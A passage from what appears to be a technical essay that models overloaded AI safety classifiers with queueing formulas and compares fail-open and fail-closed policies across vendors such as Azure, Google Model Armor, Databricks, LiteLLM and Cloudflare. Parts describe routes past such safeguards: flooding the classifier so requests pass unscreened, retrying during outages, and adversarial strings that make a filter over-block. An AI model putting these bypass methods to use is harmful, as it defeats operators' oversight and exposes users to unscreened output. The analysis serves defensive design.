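These percentages are upper bounds on the share that times out. The formula describes a queue in which everyone stays until served, but a request that gives up after T never takes a slot, and those behind it move up. *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers* presents a simple solution for the share lost, which is exact for exponential check times and which the paper describes as an excellent approximation for others. If w stands for P(wait > T) above, the exact share is

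(1 − ρ)w / (1 − ρw)

When w is small, this is close to (1 − ρ)w, which is a fifth of the upper bound in the example. The true figures are 1.2% for a limit of 100 ms and 0.06% for 250 ms.

In an overload there is no stable unlimited queue and so no w to start from. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2007), in *The M/M/n+G Queue*, give formulas that work on both sides of capacity. For a fixed limit T, their result for the share timing out reduces to

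L = ρx / (1/B(c − 1) + λJ)

where x = e^(−(cμ − λ)T), J = (1 − ρx)/(cμ − λ), and B(c − 1) is the Erlang-B result for one slot fewer. At 120 requests a second with a limit of 100 ms, x is e², or 7.39, J is 0.393 and B(9) is 0.360. So L is 8.87/(2.77 + 47.2), or 17.7%.

| Limit on waiting | Time out at 80 a second | Mean wait if checked | Time out at 120 a second | Mean wait if checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
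| 0 | 12.2% | 0 | 30.2% | 0 |
| 100 ms | 1.2% | 13 ms | 17.7% | 61 ms |
| 250 ms | 0.06% | 20 ms | 16.7% | 201 ms |
| 1 second | almost none | 20 ms | 16.7% | 950 ms |

With a waiting limit of zero, the formula reduces to Erlang-B, as Swensen (2023) also notes in *Remaining Loads in a PH/M/c Queue with Impatient Customers*. Swensen adds that limiting waits can be a simple way to control load. The table supports this, because a time limit has almost the same effect as a limit on places. The classifier finishes 100 checks a second when full, so ten waiting places correspond to a wait of about 100 ms and a hundred places to about a second. The figures in the two tables nearly match.

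In an overload, a longer timeout mostly makes people wait longer. At 120 requests a second, raising the timeout from 250 ms to 1 second leaves the share of requests that time out at 16.7%, while the mean wait for requests that get checked rises from about 200 ms to 950 ms. The requests that time out wait the full second without being checked.

All these limits apply to time in the queue, but callers more often set one limit for the whole call, including the check. The result is then very different. Sztrik's formula for total time gives about 11% of requests taking more than 250 ms at 80 requests a second with an unlimited queue. Little of this comes from queueing, because if check times are exponential with a mean of 100 ms, 8.2% of checks take longer than 250 ms even when a slot is free at once. Adding waiting room will not fix these timeouts, and adding slots can remove only the part that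 comes from queueing.

### Callers with varying patience

People vary in how long they will wait before giving up. *Designing a call center with impatient customers* (2002) points out that the usual models for staffing call centres, including Erlang-B and Erlang-C, leave out customers who hang up before an agent answers. The simplest model that includes them is Erlang-A (the A stands for abandonment), which Conny Palm, a Swedish telephone engineer, proposed as an extension of Erlang-C. In this model, each caller's patience is random, exponentially distributed with mean 1/θ, and callers leave if their wait exceeds their own patience.

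Only one step in the derivation changes. With n requests in the system and n − c of them waiting, requests leave at the rate cμ + (n − c)θ, because each waiting caller may also give up. The departure rate rises with the length of the queue, so the queue can't grow forever. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005) note in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* that the model is therefore stable at any load. It becomes Erlang-B if callers refuse to wait at all, and Erlang-C if they never give up.

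The model also has a simple link between leaving and waiting. Callers abandon the queue at a rate of θ times the mean queue length. By Little's law the mean queue length is λW, so they abandon at a rate of θλW. Dividing by the arrival rate gives

share who abandon = θW

In Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's example, 50 agents receive 48 calls a minute, each lasting a minute on average, and callers are willing to wait two minutes on average. Erlang-C, which assumes nobody hangs up, predicts a mean wait of 20.8 seconds. Erlang-A, which allows for hang-ups, predicts 3.7 seconds, with 3.1% of callers hanging up. Cutting the number of calls by 3.1% would reduce the wait only to 8.8 seconds. Hang-ups reduce it more because they happen when the queue is long, which is when a departure helps the other callers most.

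Call-centre data support the model better than its assumptions would suggest. At an Israeli bank's call centre in 1999, neither service times nor callers' patience followed an exponential distribution, but the share of callers who hung up while waiting still rose roughly linearly with the mean wait, as the model predicts.

Unlike these callers, software with a fixed timeout always waits the same length of time before giving up. Suppose waiting requests in the example classifier have exponential patience with a mean of 250 ms. At 80 requests a second, Erlang-A predicts that 3.5% leave unchecked, about sixty times the 0.06% for a fixed timeout of 250 ms. Under exponential patience, a third of requests would give up within the first 100 ms if still waiting, whereas with the fixed timeout none would leave before 250 ms. Zeltyn notes that for a given mean patience, a fixed timeout always leads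 to the fewest departures. Erlang-A therefore suits a person who may close the page at any moment, but would greatly overstate the losses from a fixed timeout.

In a large, overloaded system, the share of requests that leave unserved approaches the floor of 1 − 1/ρ whether patience is exponential or fixed, but the waits differ. At ρ = 1.2, exponential patience averaging 250 ms gives a mean wait of about 42 ms, because the least patient requests leave early and make room for the rest. With a fixed limit of 250 ms, almost every request waits nearly that long.

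Average waiting times can mislead when they exclude requests that time out. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn warn that some call centres measure only the waits of callers who reach an agent. The best policy by that measure is to answer the newest caller first, so the callers who have waited longest give up. An overloaded classifier run this way could have very short measured waits while one request in six timed out.

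Abandonment also explains why call centres can run with almost no spare capacity. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn describe one with 400 agents and 400 erlangs of calls, a load at which Erlang-C predicts an endlessly growing queue. If callers are willing to wait about as long as a call lasts, agents answer half of them immediately, the mean wait is 5 seconds, and only 2% hang up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn call this performance remarkable, but at 6,000 calls an hour, about 120 callers an hour leave without speaking to anyone. A classifier with the same figures would leave about 120 requests an hour without a verdict.

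## Should a request that cannot be screened be passed or refused?

A queue reduces the number of requests that get no verdict, but the service must still either pass those that remain unscreened (fail-open) or refuse them (fail-closed). The operator separately decides whether requests may wait for a slot, which gives four possible policies. The two policies below that use a queue assume ten waiting places.

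| Policy | Normal traffic (80 a second) | Heavy traffic (120 a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at once | 9.7 a second unscreened, no wait | 36 a second unscreened, no wait |
| Refuse at once | 9.7 a second refused, no wait | 36 a second refused, no wait |
| Wait, then pass | 0.7 a second unscreened, 14.5 ms mean wait | 22 a second unscreened, 64 ms mean wait |
| Wait, then refuse | 0.7 a second refused, 14.5 ms mean wait | 22 a second refused, 64 ms mean wait |

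When a request cannot be screened immediately, an operator can refuse it instead of passing it unscreened or delaying it. If the service refuses such requests at once, none reaches the main model unscreened and none waits, but some users get errors.

*Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, describes passing an unscreened request as putting availability ahead of security, and refusing it as the reverse. The architecture refuses by default. Many teams never choose deliberately. The engineering blog tianpan.co argues that the outcome usually depends on how someone wrote the error handling. Code that logs a timeout and carries on fails open, while code that turns any error into a refusal fails closed.

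The two policies can also conflict within one program. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The check uses a model to determine whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy, and it allows the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards would stop the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an approval.

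### The break-even ratio

Suppose a share q of overflow requests is harmful. Let H be the cost of a harmful response and R the cost of refusing a harmless request. Passing an overflow request then costs qH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − q)R. The two are equal when

H/R = (1 − q)/q

Below this ratio passing is cheaper, and above it refusing is.

| Share of overflow requests that are harmful | Break-even H/R |
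| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

If one in a thousand unscreened requests is harmful, an operator should refuse them only if a harmful response is more than 999 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The blocked share doesn't appear in this ratio. If the classifier blocks a share P of λ requests a second, the expected loss per second is λP·qH from passing them and λP·(1 − q)R from refusing them, and λP cancels when the two are compared. An operator who should refuse at 12% blocking should also refuse at 0.1%, provided q, H and R stay the same. So an operator can't use Erlang-B to decide whether to fail open or closed.

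If the cheaper option is chosen, each overflow request costs m, the lower of the expected costs of passing and refusing it. Suppose a needless refusal costs 1 cent, a harmful response costs $5, and q is 0.001. H/R is then 500, so passing is cheaper, and m is half a cent. Without a queue, the example classifier in normal traffic has 9.7 overflow requests a second, which cost about $175 an hour. An eleventh slot would prevent 3.2 of them a second and save about $58 an hour, while a fifteenth would save only about $12. This is Kai Moe's comparison again, with the cost of an overflow request in place of the income from a call.

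Estimating H and R is the hard part. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose measuring a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the useful service lost. All three measures require explicit assumptions about how much each outcome matters. Guerin and colleagues note that researchers rarely state these assumptions, and that the most common one for classification is that all errors are equally harmful.

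Anthropic's classifiers provide some evidence on R. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which together limited its usefulness in deployment. Their newer system refuses 0.05%. Refusing every overflow request in the example would add 12.2 percentage points to the refusal rate without a queue, and 0.9 points with ten waiting places. Even the smaller increase is more than twice the earlier classifier's refusal rate.

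H depends on what the main model does with a harmful request that reaches it. When Anthropic tested the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues later improved on, the model alone blocked 14% of advanced jailbreak attempts, and the model with classifiers blocked over 95%. If the main model refuses 14% of the harmful requests it receives, the break-even ratio at q = 0.001 rises only from 999 to about 1,160. If it refuses 95% by itself, as it might with cruder misuse, the ratio rises to about 20,000.

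The right answer also varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is about the main model's own decisions, but it uses similar reasoning. It asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. The model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, because they could do little damage or because the rest benefit so much. In the terms used here, H/R is above 999,999 in the first case and below 1 in the second, so no single setting for a whole service can suit both.

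An operator can't sort overflow requests by harmfulness, since that is the classifier's job, but can sort them by the product they came from and the tool an agent wants to call. The post at tianpan.co recommends deciding whether to pass or refuse requests separately for each route, because the consequences are different for a payment and a brainstorming chat.

### What a delay may cost

Let D be the cost of making one request wait for one second. With an unlimited queue and 80 requests a second, the mean wait is 20.5 ms, so waiting costs 80 × 0.0205 × D, or 1.64D a second. With no queue, the overflow requests cost 9.73m a second. The queue is therefore cheaper if

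D < 5.9m

If users would wait up to a minute rather than see an error, R is about 60D, and an operator who would otherwise refuse requests should clearly let them wait. The case for waiting is weaker when harm is so rare and mild that passing requests unscreened does little expected harm. With q at one in a million and H at 1,000R, m is only a thousandth of R. The queue is then worthwhile only if users would wait nearly three minutes rather than be refused. Otherwise, it's better to pass overflow requests at once.

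The figure of 5.9 compares an unlimited queue with none, but there are many lengths in between. In 1969 Naor solved this problem for a single server, as *Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (2022) recounts. Each customer in the system costs a fixed amount per unit of time, and the best policy is to admit customers until the queue reaches a certain length and turn the rest away. The waiting room is thus something the operator chooses, and the best size depends on the price of delay. For the example classifier in normal traffic, the M/M/c/K formulas give these sizes:

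| Cost of one second's delay | Cheapest number of waiting places |
| --- | --- |
| m | 21 |
| 3m | 8 |
| 10m | 2 |
| 30m | 0 |

When D is 10m, an unlimited queue is worse than no queue, but a queue with two waiting places is still better than none. Long queues are much harder to justify in heavy traffic. Going from ten places to a hundred prevents about 1.6 overflow requests a second but keeps about 89 more requests waiting at any moment, so it is worthwhile only if D is below about 0.02m.

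All these figures assume that the harm from delay is linear, so a two-second wait is twice as bad as a one-second wait. Queueing theorists often assume this. *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue with General Payoffs* (2025) argues that the assumption suits short waits, such as for a cup of coffee, better than long ones. Other models let the harm rise faster as the wait grows, or treat a service as fully valuable up to a deadline and worthless after it. A timeout in the calling software creates such a deadline.

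*Optimality Gap of Asymptotically-derived Prescriptions with Applications to Queueing Systems* (2012) gives a formula for costs that rise with a power of the wait. If the cost rises with the square, the formula uses the mean squared wait, which is 2C/(cμ − λ)². If a one-second wait still costs D, the break-even in normal traffic is 59m, compared with 5.9m for a linear cost, because nearly all waits are far shorter than a second. At 95 requests a second, close to capacity, the break-even is 2.9m, compared with 1.2m for a linear cost. Queueing therefore looks better in normal traffic with a squared cost, but its advantage shrinks faster as the load grows.

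### The case for passing

A service that fails closed works only when both the classifier and the main model work. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service is available 99.8% of the time, and downtime in a 30-day month doubles from about 43 minutes to 86. If one request in 1,000 is harmful (q = 0.001), a service that refuses overflow requests turns away, on average, 999 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

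Cloudflare's two global outages in late 2025 show the disruption that can result when a protective layer stops traffic. Faulty changes caused both outages, not overload. The first began when a new configuration for a machine-learning bot classifier failed. The second, Cloudflare (2025) reports, began while engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare has since changed the bot classifier so that it returns to its last working configuration or, if there isn't one, lets traffic through, which the company calls "a much better outcome than downtime". It chose whether to fail open or closed separately for each kind of failure. A missed bot usually does little harm, so this example supports failing open where H is low but is weak evidence about how to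 handle dangerous requests.

Failing closed also lets attackers block legitimate users. The post at tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 wrongly flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. An attacker who hid such a string in a shared prompt template could shut out a product's users without producing any harmful content. If overflow requests are refused, anyone who can flood the classifier can also make the service unusable.

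Passing an unscreened request is safer when other checks remain. The UK's border force used to suspend fingerprint checks on travellers with visas when queues grew long. Vine (2012), in *An investigation into border security checks*, counted 482 suspensions in about 17 months, 463 of them at Heathrow. Officers still checked those passengers against a watch list and examined their documents, and Vine accepted that this reduced the risk to some extent. A London School of Economics blog post describes limited suspensions as a normal part of running the system, needed to cope with spikes in demand.

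Vine was much more critical. The suspensions came mainly at the busiest times at the country's largest airport, and the agency had never analysed whether they increased the risk. The agency also suspended the watch-list check 354 times, mostly for health and safety reasons such as crowding, which Vine thought was probably more often than ministers had expected. Relying on the remaining safeguards is defensible only if they don't fail under the same load. A second classifier on the same overloaded hardware would probably fail along with the first.

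### The case for refusing

Refusing makes most sense where the harm would be severe or irreversible. A user who gets an error loses some time and may be annoyed, but can usually try again later. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, or a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, screening the request afterwards can't reverse the harm. H can then be millions of times larger than R, and by the break-even ratio refusing is better even when harmful requests are very rare.

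*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system for Kinyarwanda speakers. If the classifier is missing or times out, the system returns an error with an instruction to triage the patient by hand, and records no urgency level. An earlier version used a keyword matcher when no model was available. In a test, the matcher sent most of the critical cases to the routine queue, although the exact figures can't be reproduced. The developers removed it because staff wouldn't re-examine a patient who appeared to have been assessed already. Refusal does little harm here because a person can take over, which won't be true of most chat services.

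When an agent's task has several steps, refusing one unscreened tool call may not be enough. If the agent has already moved money out of one account when the classifier fails to check the next step, stopping there leaves the job half done. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises failing closed when an error interrupts a financial transaction, according to Secure Code Warrior, a training company. The software should undo the whole transaction and start again, because trying to resume it midway can create irreversible mistakes.

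YouTube faced a similar choice in 2020, when the pandemic cut its capacity for human review. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, or let software remove more videos without a human check. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that YouTube chose to let software remove more. Removals more than doubled in a quarter, and more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where the company accepted the most errors. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so the policy did hurt harmless users. But creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and the error rate for the rest can't be inferred from those appeals. YouTube also stopped issuing penalties for most videos that no person had reviewed, which lowered R.

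### Repeated attempts

An operator who learns that the classifier checks 99% of requests may conclude that it gives 99% protection. That is wrong for anyone who can try more than once. If each attempt goes unscreened with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Share passed unscreened | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
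| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.2% (no queue) | 73% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% (about ten waiting places) | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% (about twenty waiting places) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The main model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past the classifier. If it refuses 14% of such requests, as in Anthropic's test, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts at p = 1% falls from 63% to 58%.

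Real attempts aren't independent. If the 1% comes from a complete failure during 1% of the day, someone who sends 100 requests within one minute at a random time has only about a 1% chance of getting any of them through unscreened. But someone who notices the failure can send all 100 while it lasts.

Ramesh and Thomas (2026), in *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand*, found a related problem with Erlang-B. They simulated drones that need replacing when their batteries run down, with enough spares that, according to the formula, only 1% of replacement requests would go unmet. A mission failed if even one request went unmet. In the hardest scenario only 69.9% of missions succeeded, partly because each mission needed many replacements and partly because the drones ran low at the same time.

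Refusals add up in the same way. If an agent's task needs forty tool calls and the service refuses 1% of them because no slot is free, 33% of tasks meet at least one refusal. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, more than 99% do. If the agent can't retry or work around a refused call, R is the value of the whole task rather than one step.

### When overload makes harmful requests more common

The break-even ratio depends on q during the overload, which may be very different from its usual value. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on ImperialViolet by a Chrome developer, describes a similar problem in web browsers. Browsers used to ask the issuer of a website's security certificate whether it had withdrawn the certificate. If no answer came, they accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would have broken the login pages of many public networks and made every site depend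 on the issuer's servers. According to the post, the check worked 99% of the time, but an attacker able to intercept the connection could usually block the check as well, so it was likely to fail when it was needed.

Attackers can also wait for a busy period. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes models of airport screening in which an adversary poses as a passenger and picks an arrival time with heavy screening activity and many low-risk travellers. An operator who bases the policy on q averaged over a month would miss this timing.

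Suppose someone deliberately floods the example classifier, which normally gets 80 requests a second, of which 0.08 are harmful. The attacker adds 40 a second, one harmful and 39 filler, so harmful requests now make up 0.9% of the traffic. Refusing the filler does no harm, so the break-even ratio becomes the rate of genuine harmless requests divided by the rate of harmful ones, which is 79.92/1.08, or 74, down from 999. In the earlier example, with H at 500 times R, the operator should pass overflow requests in normal times and refuse them during this attack. Refusal would still turn away many genuine users, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt the service would succeed.

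Harmful content can itself cause the overload. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, people uploaded copies of the gunman's video to YouTube as often as once a second, many of them edited to avoid detection. The Independent's *New Zealand shooting* reports that executives stopped sending flagged videos to human reviewers and let software block them immediately. This also removed many harmless videos. The company accepted more errors than it did on an ordinary day because so many of the flagged uploads showed the attack.

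Even with steady traffic, overflow requests may differ from the rest. In Erlang's model, the classifier blocks requests regardless of their content, so the harmful share q is the same among blocked requests as among all requests. But a time limit on the whole call mainly cuts off long checks. If harmful prompts tend to be longer than harmless ones, they will be more common among requests that time out than among all requests.

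A service that fails open also loses information about q just when it needs it, because the classifier doesn't examine the requests that the service passes unscreened. *Comparing Decison Support Tools for Cargo Screening Processes* (2013) had this problem in a simulated border check that stopped searching lorries once the queue reached a set length. The model estimated how many lorries with hidden passengers got through from the number that officers found. Stopping the searches therefore changed the estimated total, although it could not have changed how many such lorries arrived. An operator who uses the number of requests the classifier catches to judge the level of attack could likewise see that number fall while more harmful requests were getting through.

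## What do deployed safety layers do when a check cannot be completed?

Microsoft's hosted models answer without screening if the filter can't finish, Databricks refuses the request, and Google does one or the other depending on the product and on what went wrong. Vendors rarely mention overload by name. They write about unavailable services, timeouts and exceeded quotas, and an overloaded classifier can look like any of these from outside.

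### Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers that check prompts and responses on Azure OpenAI, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. If the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. In queueing terms, a request waits up to a limit and then passes, so an overload that delayed checks past that limit would have the same result as an outage.

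If the example classifier followed this rule and let requests queue for up to 100 ms, 1.2% of them would go through unscreened in normal traffic and 17.7% in heavy traffic. Microsoft gives neither its time limit nor its capacity, so customers can't do the same calculation for Azure.

An unfiltered answer arrives with HTTP status 200, the standard web code for success. The only sign of this is an error object in the response's filter results, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application that looks only at the status code will treat the answer as screened.

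### Model Armor

Several Google products use the company's screening service, Model Armor, and they handle its failures differently. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the developer platform formerly called Vertex AI skips screening and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or doesn't operate in the region that handles the request. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

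Unlike the other two problems, Model Armor's absence from a region lasts until Google brings the service there. If Model Armor operates in the region but the customer's template (the saved screening settings) isn't there, the request fails with an error. Permission and quota problems also produce errors when the customer has set Model Armor to block violations.

Administrators of Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, can choose what happens to messages while screening is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* explains that the assistant can either let messages through or block all of them, including legitimate ones. The developer interface calls these settings FAIL_OPEN and FAIL_CLOSED. If the developer specifies neither, the request is rejected, according to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, last updated on 18 June 2026.

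The web console may have the opposite default. To block messages during a failure, administrators must turn off the switch that lets messages through, which suggests that it is on by default. If so, two administrators who never considered the setting could end up with different policies because one used the console and the other wrote code.

Developers can also call Model Armor directly. According to Google Cloud, the service then only reports what it finds, and the customer's own software decides whether to continue.

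### Quotas

A quota limits how many requests one customer may send to the classifier in a given period. By default, Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 Model Armor requests a minute, or 20 a second, and rejects any beyond that with HTTP error 429 ("too many requests"). Customers who need more have to ask for it. The example's normal traffic of 4,800 requests a minute is four times the default quota.

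A request over a customer's quota gets no check, even if the classifier has free slots. The Erlang formulas describe only the other situation, in which a request within the quota reaches a classifier that other customers have already filled.

Google's Agent Platform reports an error if a customer's own traffic exceeds the quota. If the shared screening service is so busy that it stops responding, the platform would presumably treat it as unreachable and continue without screening. Google Cloud doesn't explain the distinction, but there are practical reasons for it. A customer can arrange a larger quota, whereas only Google can repair an outage. Also, if requests over the quota went through unscreened, anyone who could flood a customer's application could turn off its screening.

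Google Cloud advises customers to estimate their peak traffic, count every check each message needs, and request a quota 20–30% above the total. In its example, 500 users a minute each cause two checks, one for the prompt and one for the response, so the customer needs at least 1,000 requests a minute and should ask for 1,200 to 1,300. If arrivals were Poisson with a mean of 1,000 a minute, the standard deviation would be about 32, and chance alone would almost never push the count past 1,200. The buffer therefore helps mainly with real surges. If traffic rose to 1,500 requests a minute and stayed there, a quota of 1,200 would reject 20% of them, which is also the minimum share that a classifier with that capacity would have to reject.

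*Quotas*, in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a similar limit for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, 1,500 calls a minute to one of its checking operations. A sudden burst may cause a throttling error even when the total for the minute is below the limit. AWS recommends spreading traffic out and retrying after random delays that grow with each attempt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports an increase in the service's limit to as many as 50 calls a second.

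The AWS quota page covers overload but not timeouts or outages. It describes how to retry a request, but not what to do with the request if the retries also fail. The same Amazon classifier could therefore fail open in one company's product and closed in another's.

### Databricks, LiteLLM and Fiddler

Databricks, a data-platform company, sells a gateway that uses a language model to judge each message. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, which documents a beta feature, the gateway blocks a request if the check fails, takes too long or returns a reply that the gateway can't read. It makes up to two attempts, allowing 15 seconds for each. Customers can reduce the number of blocked requests by naming a backup model, which takes over if the first returns a "too many requests" error or a server error.

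Databricks makes one exception, for guardrails in log mode, which record violations without enforcing anything. If a check fails in this mode, the request goes through silently. Cloudflare's AI Gateway does much the same for categories that the operator has set only to flag. Little protection is lost in either case, since flagged content would have gone through anyway, but the operator's record of violations has gaps.

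LiteLLM is gateway software that connects applications to many language models and to other companies' classifiers. Its default when a check can't be completed depends on the classifier. LiteLLM's page *PANW Prisma AIRS*, about a scanner from the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the outcome for each kind of error. By default, LiteLLM refuses the request after a rate-limit error, a timeout, a network failure or a server error. The operator can choose to let requests through in all four cases, but LiteLLM always refuses them if the credentials are wrong or the security profile is invalid.

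LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, about a classifier from the AI security company Gray Swan, describes the opposite default. If Cygnal returns an error, takes more than 30 seconds, or replies without a usable score, LiteLLM passes the request and logs the failure. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* covers a third classifier. LiteLLM refuses requests when it can't reach that service. An operator who replaces one of these products with another could unintentionally reverse the policy.

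LiteLLM's permissive setting for Prisma AIRS also lets through requests that exceed the rate limit, so it is open to the flooding attack that Google's treatment of quotas avoids. An operator might choose the setting to handle brief outages without realising that heavy traffic can trigger it too.

Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, has separate settings for two kinds of failure, with opposite defaults. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's service, it refuses the request. If the service responds but one of its internal checks has timed out or failed, the request passes. An overload seems more likely to slow the checks than to make the service unreachable, so with the default settings, an overloaded classifier could let through requests it hasn't finished checking.

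Even an explicit choice may not take effect. Fiddler warns that versions of LiteLLM older than 1.91.0 accept its settings without an error but ignore some of them, including one that controls what happens after a failure. To be sure which policy is running, an operator has to test it, for example by sending a request while the classifier is unreachable.

### Time limits of two to thirty seconds

Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps checks prompts before they reach a customer's model. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025), which uses the product's earlier name, describes how the service runs several detectors in parallel, including one for personal data and one for unsafe topics. Each analysis has a hard limit of two seconds. When time runs out, Cloudflare uses whichever detections have finished, so a prompt can reach the model without a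 result from the unsafe-topic detector.

The longer the time limit, the longer an overload can last before requests start to time out. In heavy traffic, the example classifier's backlog grows by 20 requests a second and its slots complete 100 checks a second, so a request that arrives after t seconds waits t/5 seconds. The wait therefore reaches a limit of T seconds after about 5T seconds. The table applies this to the products above, assuming that each used the example classifier with plenty of waiting room.

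| Product | Time limit | Overload before timeouts begin | After a timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | Continues with the finished detections |
| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | Refuses by default |
| Databricks | 15 seconds per attempt | 75 seconds | Tries once more, then refuses |
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | 30 seconds | 150 seconds | Passes by default |

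Once timeouts begin, about one-sixth of requests time out under any of these limits. A 30-second limit would protect the classifier from a two-minute surge, but many users would probably give up before the 30 seconds had passed.

In normal traffic, random peaks would almost never cause a timeout. With an unlimited queue, the chance that a request waits more than two seconds is 0.409 × e⁻⁴⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Unfinished checks would come mostly from sustained overloads, outages, or checks that are slow to run.

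Slow checks could matter for Cloudflare, whose unsafe-topic detector uses Llama Guard 3. The model typically adds about 500 ms in the company's AI Gateway. If check times were exponential with that mean, 1.8% of checks would take more than two seconds even with no queue. Real check times probably vary less, although Cloudflare notes that larger requests take longer.

### The Cloudflare incident of 27 October 2026

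At 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was investigating "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in AI Security for Apps. Three minutes later, it said it had identified the problem and was working on a fix (*Issues with AI Security for Apps*, 2026).

Neither notice specifies the share of prompts affected, the regions, the cause, or what happened to the prompts that the detector failed to check. "Intermittent" means some checks still worked, which would fit an overload, the loss of some machines or a software fault. The two-second rule from 2025 suggests the unchecked prompts went on to customers' models, but a failure that returned a wrong verdict or an error would have had different effects.

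A customer who wanted to review the affected prompts couldn't have told from this how many there were. At 80 prompts a second, ten minutes of traffic is 48,000 prompts, so the detector failed to check 480 if it missed 1% of them and 24,000 if it missed half.

Cloudflare has had similar incidents in related products. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026), a copy of a Cloudflare notice, reports that for 21 minutes in May 2026, AI Gateway didn't correctly scan certain prompts for data loss prevention (DLP), a check for confidential information leaving a company. This notice doesn't give the share of prompts affected either.

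IsDown's *Issues with WAF Content Scanning* (2025), a notice about a different scanning product, includes Cloudflare's estimate that a 44-minute problem potentially affected less than 1% of requests. Cloudflare doesn't specify whether this means less than 1% of all its traffic or less than 1% of the requests customers had asked it to scan, which would be far fewer requests.

The classifier also shares hardware with other services. IsDown's *Workers AI* (2026) shows that a fault in February 2026 on Cloudflare's platform for running AI models affected the company's prompt firewall, video products and image products.

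### Can anyone tell that screening was skipped?

Someone who types a prompt into an application usually can't tell when a safety check wasn't completed. Azure sends its error object to the developer's software, and the user sees an ordinary answer unless the developer has chosen to show a warning. When a service fails closed, users get an error, though they may not learn that a missing safety check caused it.

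Operators have better information, but its quality varies by vendor. When LiteLLM passes a request that Prisma AIRS couldn't scan, it adds the word "unscanned" to a response header. Refusals after a failed scan carry error code 500, while refusals of harmful content carry 400, so an operator can count the two separately. With Cygnal, the operator has to look in the logs for the status "guardrail_failed_to_respond". Databricks names the failed guardrail in its error message and gives timeouts their own code. Customers can also have Databricks record the delay and result of every check.

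Skipped checks are harder to find on Google's Agent Platform. Google Cloud documents a field that shows when Model Armor has blocked a prompt, but none that shows when the platform has skipped screening. Customers have to turn on logging to see any screening results, and would then have to search for requests without them. Gemini Enterprise allows a similar search, because its audit logs can record each verdict without storing the message.

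Cloudflare's customers may not be able to tell from the main detection field whether a check was completed. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected* defines the field as true if the list of unsafe topics found in the prompt has any entries and false if it is empty, with no third value for "not checked". If an unfinished check leaves the list empty, a rule that blocks prompts when the field is true will let the prompt through, and the log entry will look like that of a safe prompt.

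Ordinary reliability measures are of little use for detecting incomplete checks. Azure returns a success status code even when an answer is unfiltered. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, blocked queries don't violate the company's service guarantee, whether the customer has chosen to fail open or closed. A service could therefore meet its availability target in a month when many requests went unscreened or many users were refused.

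Telling callers that a check didn't run can also help attackers. An attacker with direct access to Azure's interface can read the error object and send many requests while the failure lasts. A vendor could report the failure only in the operator's logs, but that wouldn't hide it from an attacker who is also the operator, as may be the case on Azure.

None of these vendors' documents or incident notices gives the share of traffic that goes unscreened over a month or a year. The closest figure is Cloudflare's "less than 1%", which covers a single incident in another product. An Azure customer can measure its own share by dividing the number of error objects by the number of responses. If the example classifier lets requests through after they have queued for 250 ms, roughly 4,000 of 6.9 million requests a day would go unscreened in normal traffic.

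## Which assumptions of the formulas fail for AI traffic?

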